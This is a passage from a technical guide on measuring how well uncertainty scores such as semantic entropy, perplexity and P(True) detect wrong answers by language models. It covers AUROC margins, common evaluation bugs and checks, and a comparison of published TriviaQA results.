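The rarer class mostly determines the width of the interval. DeLong's estimate of the variance (the squared standard error) shows why. In the form given by *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018), it is a sum of two terms, one for each class:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{s_w}{n_w} + \frac{s_c}{n_c}$$

$s_w$ is the variance, across wrong answers, of the share of correct answers each one outranks, and $s_c$ is its counterpart for the correct answers. At chance level both are about 1/12, so the term with the smaller count contributes more. The table gives the 95 percent margins for 400 questions.

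| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Margin at AUROC 0.5 | Margin at AUROC 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 |
| 120 | 280 | ±0.06 | ±0.05 |
| 40 | 360 | ±0.09 | ±0.08 |
| 20 | 380 | ±0.13 | ±0.12 |

A model that gets 95 percent of 400 questions right makes only 20 errors, so even an AUROC of 0.62 would be compatible with chance. Adding questions that the model answers correctly barely helps. With 120 wrong answers, increasing the number of correct ones from 280 to 3,880 narrows the margin only from 0.062 to 0.052. A badly chosen ROUGE-L threshold, of the kind Santilli and colleagues describe, can also leave almost no answers in one class.

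The share of wrong answers affects how much an AUROC varies between samples but not the value it estimates, as long as the kind of errors stays the same. The share does affect the area under the precision-recall curve, which some papers also report. Precision is the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the fraction of wrong answers that are flagged. Suppose a threshold flags 60 percent of wrong answers and 20 percent of correct ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 180 wrong and 140 correct, so precision is 56 percent. If only 50 are wrong, it flags 30 wrong and 190 correct, so precision is 14 percent. The threshold's point on the ROC curve is the same in both cases.

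An uncertainty score that ranks answers at random has a precision-recall area about equal to the share of wrong answers, so chance level varies with the model and grader. This affects a result in *The Illusion of Progress*, which reports that replacing ROUGE with a judge model changes precision-recall area even more than AUROC. ROUGE labelled about twice as many of Mistral's zero-shot TriviaQA answers wrong as the judge did, so switching to the judge would have roughly halved a random score's area even if the ranking of answers stayed the same.

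McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common general rule that precision-recall area is preferable when one class is rare. They prove that correcting any one misordered pair of neighbouring answers raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises precision-recall area more when the pair is among the highest scores. This is a reason to use precision-recall area when a person will check only the most suspicious answers, whether errors are common or rare. It is a poor choice for a small test, because the measured precision-recall curve is imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare (*Resolving power*, 2023).

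### Dropping easy or hopeless questions

An experimenter may drop questions that seem too easy or too hard in order to focus on the interesting cases. This lowers the AUROC even if the uncertainty score works as well as before. Statisticians call this effect restriction of range.

| Questions | Uncertainty score | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 190 | 10 |
| Fairly easy | 2 | 140 | 60 |
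| Middling | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard | 4 | 60 | 140 |
| Nearly hopeless | 5 | 10 | 190 |

The AUROC is 0.85 over all the questions. Removing the nearly hopeless group lowers it to 0.78, and removing the easy group as well lowers it to 0.68. The model's accuracy on the remaining 600 questions is still 50 percent, and the scores and labels of those answers are unchanged. With only the middling group left, all the answers have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5.

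Keeping only questions that the model answers correctly in at least one of ten samples has a similar effect. This filter mostly removes questions on which the model is guessing. Its guesses tend to vary, so the filter discards the errors that semantic entropy detects most easily.

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive a formula for the size of the effect. If a score follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ among correct and wrong answers, then

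$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma\beta}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\beta$ is the increase in the log odds of an error for each extra unit of the score. With $\beta = 1$, the AUROC is 0.80 for a $\sigma$ of 1.2, 0.66 for 0.6 and 0.58 for 0.3. One more unit of uncertainty signals the same increase in risk in all three cases, but the answers differ less in uncertainty.

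This happens with real patients. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a study in which a heart-disease model's AUROC rose by about 0.05 for every five-year increase in the standard deviation of the patients' ages. A lower AUROC in a narrower group can also mean that the score is less closely related to the outcome there, so the narrow range may not be the reason for the drop.

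An AUROC on filtered questions validly measures how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers to questions of similar difficulty, but it isn't comparable with an AUROC from an unfiltered test. A paper that filters its questions should report how many remain after each filter, and the AUROC before and after filtering.

### Faults that produce 0.5 or less

An AUROC far below 0.5 usually means the score's sign is reversed, but this can be missed when results are averaged across models. If the sign is right for two models and reversed for two others, AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.25 average to 0.5, so the experimenter should check each model separately. Some code avoids low values by reporting the larger of the AUROC and one minus the AUROC, but this raises the average for a useless score from 0.5 to about 0.525 on the set of 400 answers.

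Misaligned rows pair each score with another question's label. This can happen when one program sorts a file or drops a failed question and another doesn't. The AUROC is then near 0.5 for every score, including simple ones such as answer length. If only the later rows are misaligned, the AUROC falls less. A score that should reach 0.80 gets about 0.65 when half the rows are aligned, and its AUROC is normal in the earlier rows and near 0.5 in the rest. Joining the files by question number prevents the problem.

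A token limit that is too low can cut an answer off before the name, as in "*The Eagle Has Landed* was written by the British author". The grader marks this wrong, but the model may have given every word a high probability, so the answer looks like a confident error. Enough such answers can bring the AUROC below 0.5. If this has happened, many answers will be exactly the maximum length and lack the end token, and accuracy will be well below that of similar tests.

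Tied scores can make the AUROC wrong if the code sorts the answers and leaves ties in file order instead of counting each tied pair as half. Suppose 200 of the 280 correct answers and 40 of the 120 wrong ones have zero entropy. Then 8,000 of the 33,600 pairs of correct and wrong answers are tied. If the file lists all the correct answers before the wrong ones, the AUROC can be off by 0.12 in either direction, depending on how the code sorts. Shuffling the rows, with each score still attached to its label, should not change the AUROC, so if it does, the code is mishandling ties.

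A classifier fitted on one model's answers can also score at or below chance on another's, as in Grünefeld and colleagues' test on a fourth model. When this happens, the AUROC on new questions is good for the original model but poor for the new one. Computing each input's AUROC separately on the new model shows whether the inputs still predict errors there and only the fitted combination has failed.

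### An order of checks

It makes sense to begin with the checks that need no new answers from the model.

1. Plot histograms of the score, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. Nearly identical shapes suggest misaligned rows or a score without information. A tall spike at one value means many ties, and wrong answers concentrated at the low end suggest a reversed sign, truncation or grading errors. If wrong answers gather at both ends, the score may be informative despite an AUROC near 0.5.

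2. Use the number of tokens in the answer as an uncertainty score. If length separates correct from wrong answers and the real score does not, the rows are probably aligned and the fault lies in the score. But the labels may simply reflect length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, repeating the sentences of Mistral's TriviaQA answers four times raised an AUROC based on ROUGE from 0.843 to 0.919, although the facts in the answers had not changed. It is also worth trying the variation in length across samples, which reached 0.806 for Llama's few-shot TriviaQA answers under a judge, not far below semantic entropy. If length does no better than chance either, misalignment is one explanation, though the length of one- or two-word answers may say little about whether they are right.

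3. Shuffle the labels at random and recompute the AUROC, a thousand times. The results should centre on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for 280 correct and 120 wrong answers. If they centre elsewhere, the code that computes the AUROC is faulty. For a trained classifier, the experimenter should shuffle before training and repeat the whole procedure, because a result that stays above 0.5 means that information about the test labels has leaked into training. Shuffling cannot reveal misaligned rows, since it destroys the alignment anyway. A useful companion test is to enter the labels themselves as the score, with 1 for wrong and 0 for correct, which must give an AUROC of 1.

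4. Read the fifty answers labelled wrong that have the lowest uncertainty. These do the most damage to an AUROC because they rank below almost every correct answer. Suppose 20 of 120 "wrong" answers have the lowest uncertainty of all and are in fact correct, and the other 100 have an AUROC of 0.80 against the correct answers. The measured AUROC is 0.67, and correcting the 20 labels raises it to 0.81. However, correcting only the labels that hurt the score would bias the result upwards. The experimenter should use the audit to find out what is wrong with the grader, then regrade every answer. Confident errors that survive the audit are real failures of the score.

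5. Rerun a published test with the same model, questions, prompt, sampling settings and grader. If the result falls within the expected margin of the published one, the code probably works, and the experimenter can change one setting at a time until the AUROC drops. Any departure from the published procedure should be on record. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, followed Farquhar and colleagues' procedure, which produces no greedy answer. One of the scores they wanted to compare needs one, so they used an answer sampled at low temperature and explained the substitution.

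## Comparing a result with published TriviaQA scores

An AUROC that passes all these checks can still be far from a published one. For semantic entropy alone, published TriviaQA values range from 0.51 to 0.85. The lowest values come from Grünefeld and colleagues, who were mainly testing two new one-answer scores and included semantic entropy for comparison.

### The gradient norm and p(1−p)

One of the two new scores measures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question, since it may have several valid answers. The other measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. In theory, epistemic uncertainty is how much an answer's probability would vary across all parameter settings that fit the training data about equally well. Training enough models to measure this is impractical, so Grünefeld and colleagues approximate it from a single model.

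Let $p$ be the probability of a token in the answer. Its gradient $g$ is a list with one number per parameter, which gives the change in $p$ for a small increase in that parameter. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the plausible parameter values, the variance of $p$ is approximately $g^\top \Sigma g$. This matrix has a row and a column for every parameter, far too many to compute for a model with billions of them. Grünefeld and colleagues replace it with the identity matrix, which treats all parameters as equally uncertain and unrelated to each other. The epistemic score is then the squared length of the gradient, or gradient norm:

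$$\text{Var}(p) \approx g^\top \Sigma\, g \approx \lVert g \rVert^2$$

The aleatoric score is $p(1-p)$, the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. For an answer of several tokens, the aleatoric score averages $p(1-p)$ over the tokens, while the gradient-based score uses the gradient of the average token probability. For example, the answer "Jack Higgins", with token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.95, gets an aleatoric score of 0.14. Both scores need one backward pass through the model and no extra answers, which made them 46 to 107 times faster than the sampling methods in the paper's timings.

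The identity matrix is a crude substitute for $\Sigma$, but the training data of most language models is not public, and estimating $\Sigma$ from other texts can be less accurate. In a test with a small text classifier, estimates from a single subject area made the uncertainty for that area too low. Their rank correlation with the ranking from the full data was 0.920 to 0.962, compared with 0.979 for the identity matrix. On toy classification problems small enough to calculate reference values almost exactly, the gradient norm's rank correlation with those values ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. A poor AUROC on trivia could therefore mean that epistemic uncertainty does not predict errors, or that the gradient norm measures it badly.

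Both scores also have a drawback for finding errors. The value of $p(1-p)$ is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls on either side, so a token with probability 0.1 gets 0.09 and looks more certain than one with probability 0.6, which gets 0.24. The gradient norm behaves similarly. If only two tokens are possible and $z$ is the difference between the raw values from which the model computes their probabilities, then

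$$\lVert g \rVert^2 = p^2(1-p)^2\,\lVert \nabla z \rVert^2$$

and the score shrinks towards zero for improbable tokens as well as for near-certain ones. Under greedy decoding, the chosen token has a probability well below 0.5 only when many candidates share the rest, but those are often the questions on which the model is guessing.

### Near-chance results on four models

Grünefeld and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B from Meta, OLMo 1B from the Allen Institute for AI, and Phi-4 from Microsoft. All four were quantized, meaning their parameters were stored with fewer bits than usual to save memory. A judge model graded the answers. The two entropy scores used ten samples per question. For P(True), the prompt contained the question, the model's original answer, and five samples. For each score, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to predict correctness and averaged the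 AUROC over 300 bootstrap runs.

| | P(True) | p(1−p) | Gradient norm | p(1−p) and gradient norm | Semantic entropy | Naive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Phi-4 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA mean | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
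| TruthfulQA mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The combined score has an AUROC of 0.61 on TriviaQA, although the paper's abstract describes it as near chance. The gradient norm alone is near chance, at 0.52.

The low entropy results are not explained by too few questions. The paper lists 7,408 TriviaQA answers for Llama 3.2 3B. If half of them were wrong, a score no better than chance would usually have a measured AUROC within 0.013 of 0.5, or within about 0.03 if each run tested only a fifth of the answers. A score with a true AUROC of 0.7 would almost never have a measured AUROC of 0.51. The published standard deviations, such as ± 0.03 for semantic entropy, are wider because they mostly reflect differences between the four models.

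The gradient norm's AUROC of 0.42 on Phi-4 is odd. A logistic regression with one input can only keep the order of the scores or reverse it. If the regression fitted to Phi-4's own answers had the right direction, the AUROC should have been about 0.58, which would raise the gradient norm's mean from 0.52 to 0.56. A few extreme values may have reversed the direction, since logistic regression uses the size of the scores and AUROC uses only their order. Computing the AUROC directly from the raw scores avoids this problem. Reversing OLMo's result would raise naive entropy's mean only from 0.52 to 0.53.

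### Whether uncertainty and correctness are independent

Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA results to how models recall facts. A model that has memorized a distorted fact may be as confident in it as in a true one, so they expect uncertainty and correctness to be "largely independent". TruthfulQA instead asks about common misconceptions, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. They argue that uncertainty should be more informative on these questions because the popular answer competes with the true one.

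The means for the two datasets only partly support this explanation. Naive entropy scored 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.51 on TruthfulQA, semantic entropy 0.55 and 0.54, and $p(1-p)$ 0.60 on both. The gradient norm and the combined score did slightly better on TruthfulQA, by 0.03 and 0.02. Only P(True) changed much, falling from 0.69 on TriviaQA to 0.55 on TruthfulQA. A model that believes a misconception will probably also judge it to be true, which may explain the drop. But this does not explain why entropy did just as badly on TriviaQA, where uncertainty should help if the explanation is right.

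P(True)'s AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.69, or 0.75 for Llama 2, also shows that the models' uncertainty carries some usable information about which of their answers are wrong. Part of this information may come from disagreement among sampled answers, because the P(True) prompt includes five of them. The experimenters did not run P(True) without these samples, so the result does not show how much comes from the samples and how much from the model's judgement of its own answer.

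The probabilities of the single graded answer also predicted errors. For three of the four models, $p(1-p)$ had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy computed from ten samples, and on Llama 3.2 3B the gap was 0.13. The paper reports the average difference as significant, but its test overstates the evidence because it treats ten overlapping splits of the same data as independent. If uncertainty were independent of correctness on factual questions, $p(1-p)$ should also have had an AUROC of 0.5.

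The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that the gradient norm was a weak predictor of trivia errors for these models. Confident errors limit every uncertainty score, but they would have to make up nearly all of a model's errors to bring a working entropy score down to 0.51.

### Results from other studies

Published AUROCs are hard to compare because nearly every paper uses its own models, prompts and grading. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a shared benchmark that runs 16 methods of detecting false answers on 17 datasets, with four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. For each question, the benchmark stores the graded answer, five samples at temperature 1.0, the token probabilities and the model's internal activations. Every method uses this same data, so differences between methods cannot come from different answers or labels. OpenAI's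 GPT-4o-mini labels each answer correct, false or an abstention, and the benchmark excludes abstentions from the AUROC.

On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy scored 0.715 and perplexity scored 0.757. Asking the model whether its own answer was correct, without showing it any alternatives, scored 0.781. A version of SelfCheckGPT scored 0.836, the highest of the methods that don't use internal activations. It uses an entailment model to measure how strongly each of the five samples contradicts the graded answer.

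SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use the same five samples here, so the gap of 0.12 comes from how the two scores are calculated. Semantic entropy doesn't use the graded answer. If that answer is Jack Higgins and all five samples are Ken Follett, the entropy is zero, while SelfCheckGPT finds five contradictions. With only five samples, many questions also have the same entropy, whereas SelfCheckGPT's probabilities rarely tie. If semantic entropy seems to predict errors poorly, a researcher can therefore try comparing the existing samples with the graded answer before generating more.

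Published scores need checking even when they come from a shared benchmark. For Qwen3-8B, *OpenHalDet* reports the same TriviaQA AUROC, 75.72 percent, for length-normalised entropy and perplexity, and the two also match on six other question-answering datasets. When the probabilities of the sampled answers are missing, its code uses those of the single answer instead, which ranks answers exactly as perplexity does. The length-normalised entropy score is therefore probably a copy of the perplexity score and not evidence about sampling.

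Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) report a near-chance result for a commercial model in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*. They gave each model 500 TriviaQA questions with five worked examples and drew ten samples at temperature 1.0. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.703 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct but only 0.555 for GPT-4o-mini (standard deviation 0.043), which is compatible with chance. For the same model, the counting version of semantic entropy scored 0.580 ± 0.032 and perplexity scored 0.622.

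The paper's own method combines the average and the highest token entropy in an answer. It ranks each among the token entropies of a reference set, then takes the square root of the product of the two ranks. This is meant to catch an answer that is fluent except at one doubtful token. On TriviaQA the method scored 0.719 for Llama and 0.636 for GPT-4o-mini, too close to perplexity's scores to show a difference with 500 questions.

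The two models were tested under different conditions, so their results don't isolate the difference between a small model and a stronger one. Llama's graded answer was greedy, while GPT-4o-mini's was a random sample at temperature 0.7, so some of GPT-4o-mini's errors may be answers it would not normally give. OpenAI's interface also returned only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, and different judges graded the two models' answers.

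The TriviaQA test also seems to have been unusually easy. The standard deviations imply that each model made only about 45 errors in 500 questions, or 9 percent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an error rate of about 31 percent in the tests by Li, Dai and Li described earlier. Villani and colleagues used a copy of TriviaQA in SQuAD format, in which a passage accompanies each question. If the prompt included the passage, the test was not closed-book. A lenient judge could also have lowered the error rate.

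The table sets these results beside others from 2025 and 2026. The one-answer score is perplexity unless the table names another.

| Study and model | Prompt | Grader | Samples | Semantic entropy | One-answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grünefeld and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | not stated | judge model | 10, temperature not stated | 0.51 | 0.64, p(1−p) |
| Grünefeld and colleagues, three other models | not stated | judge model | 10, temperature not stated | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.55 to 0.61, p(1−p) |
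| Villani and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | five examples | GPT-5.4 | 10 at 1.0 | 0.555 | 0.622 |
| Villani and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | five examples | GPT-4.1-nano | 10 at 1.0 | 0.703 | 0.727 |
| *OpenHalDet*, Qwen3-8B | chat format | GPT-4o-mini | 5 at 1.0 | 0.715 | 0.757 |
| Gabriel and Wang, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | short answer requested | Qwen2.5-14B | 10 at 0.7 | 0.724 to 0.778, agreement in meaning | 0.727 to 0.794, first token |
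| *The Illusion of Progress*, Mistral-7B-Instruct | five examples | GPT-4o-mini | 10 at 1.0 | 0.765 | 0.637 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | five examples | GPT-4o-mini | 10 at 1.0 | 0.849 | 0.826 |

It is not unusual for a one-answer score to beat semantic entropy, as one did in Grünefeld and colleagues' test. Perplexity did so in both 2026 studies in the table that report it, and Gabriel and Wang's first-token confidence had a similar small lead. But the entropy scores in Grünefeld and colleagues' results are unusually low in absolute terms.

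*OpenHalDet* also tested the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, the model on which Grünefeld and colleagues measured 0.51. Semantic entropy scored an average of 0.660 on this model over eight question-answering datasets, including TriviaQA. Its score on TriviaQA alone was probably higher, because on Qwen3-8B semantic entropy averaged 0.590 over the same datasets but scored 0.715 on TriviaQA.

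These averages are shaky, however, because some of the tests were tiny. Every HotpotQA result for Qwen3-8B's text-based and probability-based methods is a multiple of 1/128, as it would be if the test had only 64 pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, with some ties. Eight wrong answers and eight correct ones would give 64 pairs.

### Differences that might explain the gap

Several features of Grünefeld and colleagues' experiment could have lowered its entropy scores. The researchers did not vary any of these features on TriviaQA, so the paper does not identify a cause. Other results make some explanations less likely.

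**Quantization.** Villani and colleagues ran their open models without quantization, but this experiment had no full-precision run for comparison. Quantization does not generally remove the information that separates right answers from wrong ones. P(True) reached 0.75 on the quantized Llama 2. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) trained correctness probes on the internal activations of three models, including a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B. On TriviaQA, three established kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.870 and 0.934 for that model, compared with 0.821 to 0.879 for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

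One of those probes comes close to testing semantic entropy. In its original form, it learns to predict a question's semantic entropy from the model's activations, and it scored 0.870 on the 4-bit model. That score would be hard to reach if the model's semantic entropy were unrelated to its errors. The evidence is indirect, though, because some later versions of the probe, including the one in *OpenHalDet*, learn from correctness labels instead. A direct test would compute semantic entropy for one model with and without quantization.

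**Base or instruction-tuned model.** The paper names "Llama 3.2 3B" without specifying whether it used the base or instruction-tuned version. Either type can produce useful entropy scores. Kuhn and colleagues got 0.83 from OPT, which had no instruction training, and instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters have scored between 0.70 and 0.85. The version might still matter in combination with the prompt, because a base model without worked examples may continue past the answer and write new questions.

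The description of the experiment does not include the prompt or the answer length. In *The Illusion of Progress*, leaving out the worked examples made Llama's length-normalised entropy much worse at predicting errors but hardly affected its semantic entropy. An open answer format could therefore explain much of the weakness in naive entropy, but the weakness in semantic entropy would need another explanation. Full-sentence answers might be the cause, since they lowered all six scores in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. They might affect P(True) less because it does not average over the wording of an answer. The results here fit that pattern, but confirming the explanation would require a run with short answers.

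**Sampling.** Ten samples have been enough for good results in other tests. The sampling temperature is unknown, and a low temperature could have made semantic entropy predict errors at close to chance level, as it did in Song and colleagues' test. We also don't know whether the graded answer was decoded greedily or sampled at random.

**Missing answers.** The paper's comparison of P(True) with the gradient norm uses 7,885 TriviaQA answers for Llama 2, 7,408 for Llama 3.2, 4,670 for OLMo and 3,270 for Phi-4. OLMo and Phi-4 also have far fewer answers on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. The paper counts 811 answers for Llama 2 but only 455 for Phi-4. Something removed many of OLMo's and Phi-4's answers, and this would lower their AUROC if it removed the easiest or hardest questions. Missing answers are unlikely to explain why Llama 3.2 has the lowest semantic entropy score, because it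 kept 794 of its 817 TruthfulQA answers.

**Grading errors.** As in most of the other studies, a judge model labeled each answer by comparing it with the references. Random grading errors can't have made a good semantic entropy score look poor, because P(True) was measured against the same labels and reached 0.75 on Llama 2. By the formula given earlier, random errors shrink an AUROC's distance from 0.5 by the factor $1-a-b$. The true AUROC of P(True) can't be above 1, so this factor must be at least 0.5. Semantic entropy's measured 0.56 then corresponds to a true value of at most 0.62. For Llama 3.2 3B, where the combined score reached 0.67, the same reasoning puts the true value for semantic entropy at about 0.53 or less.

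The P(True) results also show that the labels were matched to the right answers, since P(True) would otherwise have been at chance too. Any fault must therefore affect the ten samples or the entropy calculation. Someone who gets the same pattern, with a working self-assessment score and near-chance entropy, should read the samples for a few dozen questions to see whether they are nearly all identical, differ only in wording, or continue past the end of the answer. It would also help to check that the samples are matched to the right questions in the file, because a mismatch would spoil both entropy scores without affecting $p(1-p)$.

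### How common near-chance results are

Eight of the studies discussed so far report results for semantic entropy on TriviaQA separately, and four of them include an AUROC below 0.60. Only Grünefeld and colleagues found an AUROC that low for every model they tested. Villani and colleagues found one for GPT-4o-mini, Song and colleagues for GPT-3.5-Turbo at the lowest temperature, and Nguyen and colleagues for Falcon-11B, using beam search to generate samples and ROUGE-L to grade answers. Most of the other values are between 0.67 and 0.85. These eight studies are not a random sample of the literature, and papers that propose or build on entropy scores may be less likely to publish failures.

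Entropy scores that do not group answers by meaning are more sensitive to the prompt. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length-normalised entropy scored between 0.56 and 0.64 for both models without worked examples, whichever grader was used, and between 0.69 and 0.83 when the prompt included examples. A near-chance result for this kind of score is therefore unsurprising when the prompt leaves the answer format open.

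Token probabilities from a single short answer rarely score that low. Most published values for perplexity, total log probability and first-token confidence are between 0.62 and 0.89. The exceptions usually involve long answers or an unsuitable formula, such as the highest token probability in the answer, which Orgad and colleagues found to predict errors no better than chance. The gradient norm has only one set of TriviaQA results, from 0.42 to 0.60, which is too little evidence to predict how it would do under another setup.

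The confidence that a model states in words is more often a weak predictor of its errors. Its AUROC was 0.577 for Qwen3-8B in *OpenHalDet*, 0.61 to 0.77 in Gabriel and Wang's tests, and 0.57 to 0.61 for GPT-5.4 in *Beyond Calibration*. Asking the model whether a given answer is true does better, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.78 across Grünefeld and colleagues' four models and Qwen3-8B. The probes in Fujikawa and Sato's comparison all scored above 0.82, but they were trained on thousands of labelled answers.

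There is less evidence for large models, and it is mixed. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had the highest probe results of the three models that Fujikawa and Sato tested, so its errors were still detectable. In *OpenHalDet*, however, semantic entropy averaged 0.587 over the question-answering datasets for Qwen3-14B and 0.590 for Qwen3-8B, so it did not work better on the larger model. GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.555 may be an early sign that entropy works less well on strong commercial models, but this evidence is weak because the score is based on only about 45 errors and the graded answer was randomly sampled. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of long reasoning before the answer, so they don't provide an expected range for reasoning models.

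Published results suggest a semantic entropy AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85 when an instruction-tuned model of 7 to 8 billion parameters gives short answers, a judge model grades them, and the entropy is computed from five to ten samples at a temperature between 0.7 and 1.0. In that setup, an AUROC below 0.60 on several hundred questions would be unusual, and the experimenter should look for a fault before concluding that the model's uncertainty does not predict its errors. It would be much less surprising with a low temperature, full-sentence answers, or a model that makes very few errors.

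## Why confidence and correctness come apart

Even a perfectly calibrated model's confidence can fail to separate its correct answers from its errors. Suppose such a model gives half its answers with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.5, so it is right on 90 percent of the first half and 50 percent of the second. Ranking the answers by confidence gives an AUROC of only 0.74. A sixth of the errors have a confidence of 0.9, and more than a third of the correct answers have a confidence of 0.5.

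An AUROC well below 1 usually means that too many wrong answers look certain or too many correct ones look uncertain. Wrong answers look certain mainly when the model repeats the same mistake in every sample. Correct answers can look uncertain when the question has several acceptable answers.

### The ceiling set by ties

Semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, whenever all the samples agree, so it gives a unanimous wrong answer the same score as a unanimous correct one. These ties limit the AUROC. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers with a score of zero, and $c$ the share of correct answers with that score. Each pair of one wrong and one correct answer then falls into one of four cases, depending on whether each answer's score is zero.

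| Wrong answer | Correct answer | Share of pairs | Points per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowest score | lowest score | $wc$ | ½ |
| lowest score | higher score | $w(1-c)$ | 0 |
| higher score | lowest score | $(1-w)c$ | 1 |
| higher score | higher score | $(1-w)(1-c)$ | at most 1 |

Adding up the points gives

$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-w) + \frac{wc}{2}$$

If 40 percent of the wrong answers and 80 percent of the correct ones have zero entropy, the AUROC cannot exceed 0.76, however well entropy ranks the remaining answers. If those shares are 70 and 90 percent, the AUROC must lie between 0.585 and 0.615. The range is narrow because the AUROC compares each wrong answer with each correct one, and in the second example both answers have nonzero entropy in only 3 percent of these pairs.

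An experimenter can count $w$ and $c$ from existing scores. If the measured AUROC is 0.60 and the ceiling is 0.615, almost all of the loss comes from unanimous samples, whereas if the ceiling is 0.76, the score also ranks the other answers badly.

The ceiling depends on both the model and the number of samples. Drawing more samples breaks many of the ties when the model gives its wrong answers a probability of about 0.9, but it hardly helps when the probability is 0.99, because ten samples will still all agree about 90 percent of the time. Scores based on token probabilities rarely tie, so they don't have this ceiling, but a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99 will still be ranked as less uncertain than most correct answers.

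### Separating unanimous answers with logits

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the tied answers using information that probabilities leave out. A model first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With two candidate tokens, logits of 20 and 15 give probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007, and so do logits of 10 and 5. Ma and colleagues argue that the overall level of the logits is informative, because earlier studies found higher logits for inputs that resembled a model's training data.

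Their score keeps the grouping step of semantic entropy and replaces the entropy. For a group $C$ of answers with the same meaning, it is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples, $T_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of its token at position $t$. High logits give a low score, which Ma and colleagues call low energy, by analogy with stable states in physics. When all the samples agree, the score is minus the average logit over all of them, which differs from question to question even though the entropy is always zero.

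The tests used TriviaQA with two models, Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. The unanimous columns cover only questions whose samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is identical for all of these questions, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC is 0.5.

| | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic energy, all | Semantic entropy, unanimous | Semantic energy, unanimous | Wrong answers among unanimous |
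|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 24.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.500 | 0.658 | 14.1% |

The last column comes from the paper's areas under the precision-recall curve for semantic entropy, which here equal the share of correct answers. Ma and colleagues write that nearly half of the unanimous answers are wrong in some datasets. That fits Qwen3-8B on a set of Chinese questions, where 44 percent were wrong. On TriviaQA, between one in seven and one in four were wrong.

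The paper does not report the size of the unanimous group, but its other results limit how large the group could be. By the formula for the ceiling, an AUROC of 0.696 for Qwen3-8B is possible only if at most 61 percent of its wrong answers had unanimous samples. The limit for ERNIE is 50 percent. A rough calculation from the AUROCs and precision-recall areas suggests that the group contains about 60 percent of the questions for Qwen3-8B and 70 percent for ERNIE, and around 40 percent of each model's errors. These estimates imply a ceiling of 0.75 to 0.78 for semantic entropy in this test, not far above its actual scores.

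Breaking the ties adds $wc(B - \tfrac{1}{2})$ to the overall AUROC, where $B$ is the new score's AUROC among the tied answers. With the estimates above, that is about 0.04 for Qwen3-8B and 0.05 for ERNIE, which is most of the improvement that Ma and colleagues measured. The new score still separates correct from wrong tied answers only weakly. For Qwen3-8B, keeping 95 percent of the correct unanimous answers would also mean keeping 87 percent of the wrong ones.

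The experiment doesn't show that logits are needed, because it compares them only with semantic entropy, which cannot work on these questions. Perplexity also varies among unanimous answers, since a model may give the same name a probability of 0.99 on one question and 0.85 on another, but Ma and colleagues did not test whether it would do as well as the logits. They also acknowledge that the theory has a weakness, because training does not directly fix the size of the logits. Logits resemble energies only because of side effects of how developers initialise and regularise a model.

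### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model may repeat a wrong answer because it learned a false fact. In other cases it can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for this second kind of error in TriviaQA and Natural Questions, using Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each with and without instruction tuning.

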